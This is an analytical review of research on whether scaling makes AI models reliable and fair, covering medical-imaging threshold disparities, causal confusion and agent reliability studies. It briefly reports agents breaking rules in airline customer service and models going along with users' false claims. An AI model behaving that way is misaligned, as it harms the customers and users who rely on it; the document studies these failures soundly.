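Huang, Chen and colleagues pretrained a model on 1.55 million brain scans from one health system (*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, 2026). Using all the scans instead of a fraction raised AUROC by 1.3%, and increasing the total parameters from about 121 million to 429 million raised it by 1.5–1.9%. In most cases, the model also remained about as accurate when they fine-tuned it at one institution and tested it at another without further training. This cross-institution test is stricter than the one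 for electrocardiograms, and its result supports the case for pretraining.

But their model beat one pretrained on more than three times as many scans, and its lead was larger at its own health system than at an outside hospital. Adding 25,000 poor-quality scans to a subset of the training data lowered performance. A hospital may also get more from its own images than from a larger general model. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), models further pretrained on as few as 30,000 X-rays from one centre beat publicly available models on that centre's data. This fits *The Data Addition Dilemma*, in which records from similar hospitals helped more than records from dissimilar ones.

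### Equal ranking, unequal error rates

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. To act on a score, a hospital also needs a threshold above which the model reports the disease. Suppose a model scores eight patients in each of two groups, and the hospital uses a threshold of 45 for everyone:

| Group | Scores without the disease | Scores with the disease | AUROC | False positives | Cases found |
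|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 50 | 40, 60, 70, 80 | 0.94 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| B | 30, 40, 50, 70 | 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.94 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Every score in group B is 20 points higher, so the ranking within each group is identical. But group B has twice as many false alarms and no missed cases. Setting group B's threshold to 65 would equalize the two groups' error rates without retraining.

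A better model can still produce many false positives in one group. Suppose a new model ranks patients perfectly within each group, so its AUROC is 1.00 in both, but it gives everyone in group B without the disease a score between 50 and 70. At a threshold of 45, all of those patients are false positives.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 133 classifiers. Of these, 117 each detected one of 13 findings in chest X-rays, and the rest dealt with skin or retinal images. The researchers built the classifiers on 13 public encoders, which are pretrained models that turn an image into a list of numbers. They froze each encoder, trained a simple classifier on its output, and set one threshold that would catch 80% of cases in validation data.

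They had data on race for X-rays from two American hospitals. These are the results for the 117 X-ray classifiers, where each difference is between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values:

| | MIMIC-CXR hospital | CheXpert hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Median difference in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median difference in AUROC expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
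| Classifiers with a significant difference in false-positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false positives, per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Same difference expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

Among patients under 40 at the MIMIC-CXR hospital, the models produced fewer false positives for Hispanic or Latino patients than for White patients, but they also missed more real findings. They wrongly reported a finding in a median of 13 of 100 X-rays for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 of 100 for White patients. They caught 50 of 100 real findings for Hispanic or Latino patients and 70 of 100 for White patients.

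The models may still have ranked some groups less accurately than others, even though the AUROC differences weren't significant. At the MIMIC-CXR hospital, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, so the tests could have missed smaller ones. When patients from all the hospitals were pooled, however, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUROC. This was probably because the racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, which can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races.

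To see whether pretraining mattered, Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 X-ray classifiers, 286 using 22 encoders they had pretrained themselves and 13 using an encoder with random weights and no pretraining. Again, no racial difference in AUROC was significant within either hospital. The median racial difference in false positives, averaged over the two hospitals, was 9.2 per 100 for the public encoders, 9.6 for encoders pretrained on equal numbers of images from each racial category, and 9.3 for the encoder with random weights.

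Pretraining on X-rays and their reports gave a higher AUROC over all patients than the two other pretraining methods. It also gave a smaller racial difference in false positives in 51 of the 54 comparisons where that difference changed significantly, but no method removed the difference. The study did not isolate the effect of model size, although it included three sizes of one encoder, DINOv3, and the difference was significant for at least 12 of the 13 findings with each size.

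These results count against the claim that bigger pretraining is enough, and they suggest checking each group's threshold first, which is simpler. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test that remedy, and it would not solve everything. For 64 of the 117 classifiers, AUROC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals, so these classifiers ranked patients better in some age groups than in others. Even overall ranking can mislead, as it did on the chest X-rays where models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on most of the images.

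### Different uses of one pretrained model

Developers can also improve a medical model by changing how they use its features. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept the pretrained X-ray model Rad-DINO frozen and compared three add-ons: a linear classifier, a small neural network with 0.6 million parameters, and an attention module with 38 million parameters that drew on several of Rad-DINO's layers.

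The attention module had the highest AUROC on all eight tasks. On pneumonia, for example, the three scored 0.791, 0.812 and 0.855. But a higher AUROC did not always come with smaller differences between groups. Compared with the linear classifier, the attention module had smaller racial differences for lung lesions but consistently larger ones for pneumonia. Only differences between imaging views, such as front and side, shrank fairly steadily. Some of these changes may be noise, since Lotfinia and colleagues found that racial differences of several hundredths in AUROC can arise by chance on data from the same hospital.

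Gupta and colleagues varied which layers the attention module used. The early layers held the least information about race, but using them produced some of the largest differences between groups. Developers therefore can't infer fairness from overall accuracy or from how well a model can identify race. The comparison covered only one dataset and used only AUROC, so it would have missed differences that appear at a shared threshold.

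### Half a million synthetic X-rays

If a patient group has too few X-rays, a developer can try generating more. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models with Finely-Controllable Synthetic Data*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on about 68,000 real X-rays, along with their reports and the patients' age, sex and race. They then prompted it for images of each report's findings in both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, which produced 565,000 synthetic images.

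Mixing synthetic images with 66,000 real ones raised AUROC at three of four outside hospitals or collections, but the gains levelled off at about 300,000 synthetic images. Pretraining on the synthetic images and then fine-tuning on the real ones worked better. This method needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match a model trained on all 66,000 without synthetic data.

The table compares training on real images alone with synthetic pretraining followed by real images. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst subgroups. Underdiagnosis is the share of patients with a finding whom the model classifies as having none.

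| Test data | AUROC, all patients | AUROC gap by sex and race | AUROC gap by sex and age | Underdiagnosis gap by sex and race | Underdiagnosis gap by sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (ID) | 0.772 → 0.798 | 0.149 → 0.149 | 0.110 → 0.104 | 0.260 → 0.210 | 0.614 → 0.519 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 → 0.732 | 0.051 → 0.038 | 0.114 → 0.085 | 0.123 → 0.099 | 0.434 → 0.346 |
| NIH | 0.661 → 0.726 | – | 0.210 → 0.168 | – | 0.349 → 0.269 |
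| PadChest | 0.721 → 0.781 | – | 0.295 → 0.315 | – | 0.603 → 0.490 |

Accuracy rose in nearly every subgroup, but the AUROC gap between groups defined by sex and race did not change on MIMIC-CXR, and the gap between groups defined by sex and age grew on PadChest. Underdiagnosis gaps shrank on every dataset, by 19.3% on average, but some remained very large. On MIMIC-CXR, the model still missed findings 52 percentage points more often in the worst sex-and-age group than in the best.

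This is good evidence that pretraining on more varied data can improve results both at outside hospitals and across patient groups. It is weaker evidence for scale alone, because none of the training strategies used unbalanced synthetic images, so the benefit of balance can't be separated from the benefit of quantity. The generator also did worst on the group with the fewest real images. About 98,000 synthetic images of Asian patients passed checks for matching the requested age, sex and race, compared with about 156,000 for each of the other groups. Asian women were the only subgroup whose AUROC did not improve significantly, although the test data may also have included too few of them to detect a gain.

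## Is scale enough for trustworthy behaviour?

Scale improves many of the qualities that make a model trustworthy, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is enough. Larger models usually give more correct answers and are often more stable when someone rewords a question. But they don't reliably behave the same way twice, and adding parameters or data can't settle what counts as a good answer when users disagree.

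People who argue about the limits of scale often defend different claims, and not all of them imply that scale is useless. Suppose a model gets 40% of a group's cases wrong and 10% of everyone else's. If a model ten times as large still gets 40% of the group's cases wrong, scale doesn't help the group. If the larger model gets 30% of the group's cases and 7% of everyone else's wrong, scale helps but leaves a gap. The developer might also have reached 20% for the group by adding a few thousand examples from that group. Scale still helps in that case, but the added examples help more for the money.

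### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that can use more and more computing power. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, so general methods overtake handcrafted ones within a few years. In chess and Go, for instance, programs that relied on large-scale search and learning beat programs built around human understanding of the game.

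The scaling hypothesis holds that the loss curves fitted by Kaplan and colleagues and others will continue far beyond the models tested so far, and that lower loss will bring broad competence. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model's capacity to the width of a telescope's aperture, and the length of training or amount of unique data to the exposure time. Increasing either brings out finer detail, which for a model means weaker correlations in the data. This would explain how scale could help rare groups, whose patterns are weak in the data as a whole.

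Much evidence fits this view. Accuracy on unfamiliar images has risen along with accuracy on familiar ones, and the AI proofs of 2026 combined learning with search at enormous scale. But Sutton's essay is about which research methods work best in the long run, and a method can work best on average while some groups fall further behind, as Nigerian English did in the relative scaling laws. Finer detail also isn't always useful. For example, the make of an X-ray scanner shows up as a faint pattern that predicts a diagnosis in one hospital but may not in another.

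The hypothesis is also hard to test unless its supporters predict which failure will disappear and at what scale, not just that average loss will fall.

One can accept the bitter lesson and still use some remedies other than scale. Rebalancing a dataset, for example, is also a general method, and it works with any network. Someone may have to decide which groups to balance, which takes some human knowledge, but far less than writing rules by hand for recognising birds.

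### Data that fit more than one explanation

A model trained only to predict recorded data may be unable to identify which features cause an outcome, however much data it has. Researchers call this causal confusion.

For example, people carry umbrellas and take taxis when it rains. A model with data on umbrellas and taxis, but not on the weather, will find that umbrellas predict busy taxis. Suppose that when people carry umbrellas, taxis are busy on 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. Then

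P(busy | umbrellas) = 0.9 × r + 0.3 × (1 − r),

where r is the share of umbrella days on which it actually rains. In a city where r is 80%, taxis are busy on 78% of umbrella days. In a city where r is 30%, they are busy on 48%. A model trained on equal numbers of umbrella days from both cities, with nothing to identify the city, learns 63%, which is wrong by 15 points in each. A hundred times as much data from the same two cities would make the estimate of 63% more precise, but it would still be wrong in both.

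The mistake gets worse when someone acts on the prediction. A taxi company that handed out umbrellas to increase demand would not get more customers. Causal inference distinguishes P(busy | umbrellas), the probability that taxis are busy when an observer sees umbrellas, from P(busy | do(umbrellas)), the probability that they are busy when someone hands umbrellas out. Recorded data don't determine the second probability without further assumptions.

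The argument against relying on scale then has three steps:

1. Developers pretrain models to predict a fixed collection of data, so any feature that improves prediction lowers the loss, whether or not it is a cause.
2. The collection leaves out some causes, so the model relies on visible substitutes, and these work differently in different places. More data of the same kind doesn't reveal which features are the causes.
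3. People use the model to make decisions, and those decisions create conditions that the collection doesn't contain.

A contributor to the online discussion *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* tentatively concludes that AI companies may be scaling the wrong thing. On this view, models should learn to predict the consequences of actions instead of the next piece of a static dataset.

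Supporters of scale reply that a large network can infer a hidden cause from other clues. If the data include puddles or the city's name, the model can learn a different estimate for each place, and more varied datasets contain more such clues. They add that training text also describes causes directly and reports the results of experiments, and that people also learn most of their science by reading, with few ever running a controlled trial. Sceptics answer that a model can repeat causal facts, or do well on one set of problems about them, without applying them reliably in new situations.

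Scale may also help a model drop shortcuts, because prediction is a form of compression and a single true cause may describe a huge dataset more briefly than thousands of separate shortcuts. But whether the cause or the shortcut gives the shorter description depends on how often the data break the shortcut. In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, the shortcut required less memorisation when exceptions were rare.

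The most practical reply is that developers keep training models after pretraining. On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer was enough to make a network use what it had learned about birds. But further training on recorded data could replace old shortcuts with new ones that suit the new conditions. Reinforcement learning provides some of the information that recorded data lack, because the model acts and its training depends on the results.

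The argument is therefore sound for a model that only predicts fixed data, but weaker for today's systems, which also learn by acting. It shows that such data can leave the cause undetermined, but not that a larger model will rely on the wrong feature. We need experiments to learn how often that happens, and the study of 194 vision-language models found no consistent benefit from extra parameters.

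### Whose idea of good performance?

All these comparisons assume that a test score measures what users want. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, question that assumption. Their argument has four parts:

1. A score reflects the people whose data are in the test set.
2. Larger datasets contain more communities.
3. Different communities can have incompatible ideas of what a good result is.
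4. The risk of such conflicts therefore grows with the size of the dataset.

The second part follows from simple probability if the sampling is random. A random sample of n people includes at least one member of a group with population share s with probability

1 − (1 − s)^n.

A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up one person in 10,000. For a sample of 100,000, the chance is more than 99.99%. Web data are not a random sample, so some communities remain missing however large the dataset is, including people who rely on radio or speak languages with little text online.

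Diaz and Madaio are concerned with cases where groups would judge a model by different measures. This is a different problem from subgroup gaps in accuracy. When a speech recogniser makes more errors for Black speakers than for Asian speakers, both groups would accept the measure. Diaz and Madaio cite research showing that fairness in India involves caste and religion, and that measures designed around American discrimination law can miss these. They also cite a survey covering 233 countries and territories, in which people disagreed about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

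The choice of measure also mattered in Haq and Saldías' dialect experiment, where requests in African American English got better answers by some measures and worse ones by another.

The argument's weakness is that it is almost entirely conceptual. Diaz and Madaio show that a model could improve on the standard measure while getting worse on a community's own measure, but they don't measure how often this happens as models grow. Many scaling studies also test every model on the same fixed test set, so the number of communities in the test doesn't grow with the training data. And for many tasks there is little disagreement about what counts as good. For example, nearly everyone wants a transcript to contain the words the speaker said. The objection is strongest for advice, moderation and other judgements that have no single right answer for a larger dataset to reveal.

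### More answers, including wrong ones

A model can become more capable without becoming easier to rely on, even when everyone agrees on the right answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a list. They worded each kind of question in 15 ways and asked people how hard the questions were.

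Larger models answered more questions correctly, and questions that people found hard were also harder for the models. But every model family made errors on even the easiest questions. A model could add numbers with more than 50 digits and still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and "avoidance", where a model gave no usable answer. Avoidance fell sharply in the newer models, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Suppose a small model answers 10 of 100 questions correctly, 30 wrongly and 60 not at all, while a larger one answers 40 correctly, 40 wrongly and 20 not at all. The larger model gets four times as many questions right, but it also gives ten more wrong answers, and two-thirds of its failures look like real answers, compared with a third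 of the small model's.

To separate the effects of size and later training, Zhou and colleagues compared LLaMA and BLOOM models with versions of them that had received instruction training or human feedback. The additional training greatly reduced avoidance and increased wrong answers. Among models without it, wrong answers also became considerably more common as training compute increased, as did correct ones.

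However, the models without further training often produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so much of the early avoidance was a failure to answer rather than caution. Part of the change is that larger models gave answers at all. Zhou and colleagues also found that larger and further-trained models were more stable when the wording changed. The title of their paper is therefore broader than its results. All the models are now old, and none used tools or the long reasoning that is common today.

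### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

A more recent study reached a similar conclusion about agents, which use tools and take several actions to complete a task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where average success is not enough. They divided it into four dimensions with 12 measures in all:

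| Dimension | What they measured | Newer models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five identical runs had the same outcome, actions and cost | Little improvement | Often worse |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Modest gains with rewording; the rest was already high | Generally better |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success | Better calibrated, but not always better at flagging failures | Generally better calibrated |
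| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how badly | Markedly fewer violations | Generally better |

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

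The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a high average. That is a good reason, but it means the overall score does not reflect the marked fall in safety violations.

The result on consistency depends partly on the formula. For each task, the researchers calculated

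outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, but so does an agent that fails on all five. With four successes the score is 0.36, and with three it is 0.04. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five therefore becomes much less consistent, although anyone would prefer it.

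Smaller models may score as more consistent partly because they fail more tasks every time, and the formula counts those failures as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways. The developers don't publish the sizes of these models, so the comparison relies on which versions they market as smaller or larger.

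Inconsistent results are still a problem for users. If two customers with the same ticket ask for a refund and only one gets it, the airline's average accuracy doesn't help the other. *Beyond accuracy* found the same problem when it ran 12 language models three times each as tools for automating medical assessments. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run, so a test with a single run could have ranked them among the best.

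Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent, and so would need no separate test of reliability, but they point out that agents are far from 100% accuracy. By their formula, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a consistency of only 0.64, and at 99% it has 0.96. Enough progress in accuracy would therefore make agents consistent too. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks is also 90% accurate, but its owner can learn not to give it those tasks.

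Some of the apparent unreliability came from errors in the tests. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents' confidence matched their success much better on these tasks, because wrong answers in the key had made correct agents look overconfident. With only 26 tasks, the remaining differences between models are less certain.

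### Random errors and reworded questions

Comparisons within one model family give cleaner evidence about size. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, and asked each model the same questions at least 30 times. They then divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, such as choosing the same wrong option every time, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Their measure of "incoherence" is variance divided by total error.

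Total error fell as the models grew. The remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed about as coherent or became less so. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Errors were also less coherent on questions that required longer reasoning, in Qwen3 and in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

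Random error can fall even as its share of total error rises. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 20 and a variance of 20, and a larger one has a bias² of 6 and a variance of 14. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 50% to 70%, but the larger model has less of both kinds of error.

Random errors are also easier to reduce without a larger model. With squared error, averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. Averaging seven answers from the larger model in the example would cut its variance from 14 to 2 and its total error from 20 to 8. If error falls with compute at an exponent of 0.1, achieving the same reduction through scale would take nearly 10,000 times the training compute. This comparison somewhat favours averaging, because a developer pays for training once but for the extra answers every time someone uses the model. Averaging also can't help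 after an agent has deleted a file, and it doesn't reduce bias. If a model calls every bird over water a waterbird, it will still mislabel landbirds over water when seven of its answers are averaged.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reworded questions instead of repeating the same wording. An AI model paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, and two automatic checks discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. The table shows the Qwen3 models' accuracy on school mathematics problems. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the error rate over all wordings divided by the error rate on the original wording.

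| Parameters | Original wording | Average over all wordings | Majority vote over all wordings | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 1.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 77.4% | 81.4% | 1.3 |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 85.6% | 90.7% | 1.6 |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 87.0% | 91.6% | 1.9 |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 89.0% | 93.1% | 2.0 |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 88.9% | 92.4% | 1.9 |

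Increasing model size made the models much more accurate with every kind of wording. But each model still lost between four and just over six points when the wording varied, and the ratio of error rates grew. Some of this loss may come from faulty paraphrases that changed a question's answer. Human reviewers agreed that 92–98% of the pairs they checked had the same meaning, and stricter checks did not change the researchers' conclusions.

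Faghih and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 models were more consistent across paraphrases, though considerable instability remained. In the agent study, larger models were often less consistent, but that study compared repeated runs of the same long tasks rather than answers to reworded questions.

A majority vote can compete with model size. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.6% with the vote, compared with 88.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model answering one wording at a time. But the vote requires an answer to every version of the question, so it may take as much computation as using the larger model. In training, Wang and colleagues improved results in rare languages more by repeating existing examples than by collecting ten times as much data.

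### A new release is not a test of scale

People often judge the effect of scale by comparing a new model with the one it replaces. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones when handling airline customers. On GAIA, however, some of the most recent models were worse at *discrimination*, the ability to give higher confidence to tasks they complete than to tasks they fail.

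A model can improve in calibration without improving in discrimination. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence for every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone identify which tasks failed.

We can't infer the effect of scale from either change. A new release may have more parameters, but its developer has usually also changed the training data, the reinforcement learning, the safety training and the time spent on reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately trained for calibration and safety, but the companies keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't confirm it.

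Comparing models whose sizes are public shows how much changes other than size can matter. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models could follow ten slightly different versions of the same kind of instruction. Llama 3.3 scored 71.0 and its predecessor, Llama 3.1, scored 57.1, although both have 70 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, but the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters was more reliable than the one with 32 billion.

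Later training can also reduce reliability. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) fine-tuned models to respond more warmly and asked them factual questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and by 4.9 on general knowledge. The pattern held for models from 8 billion to trillions of parameters, so greater size didn't prevent it.

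*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the leading models of the time were almost equally good at abstract reasoning but differed widely in how they handled a user's false claims. On a scale where 1 means a model never went along with the false claims, Claude Opus 4.1 and the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 1.00 and Grok 4 scored 0.25. The comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but it shows that strong reasoning doesn't guarantee resistance to a user's errors.

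### Tasks without an answer key

The gap between capability and reliability may be largest where nobody can check the result automatically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents had written.

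A plausible reason for such a gap is that Sutton's two general methods, search and learning, both need a signal that separates success from failure. A proof checker provides one for mathematics. For a research paper or personal advice, the signal usually comes from people, who are slow and expensive and don't always agree, or from another model, which also makes mistakes.

The evidence that the gap is *growing* is weaker. One round of rejected papers shows that agents fell short of the reviewers' standard, but not whether they are catching up. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which would answer that question. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the study of agent reliability, so the two sources are not fully independent.

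Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone and fails unpredictably. Human review doesn't catch every error, though. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge models' answers, the reviewers often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they recognised as difficult. Errors by both models and reviewers were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to verify.
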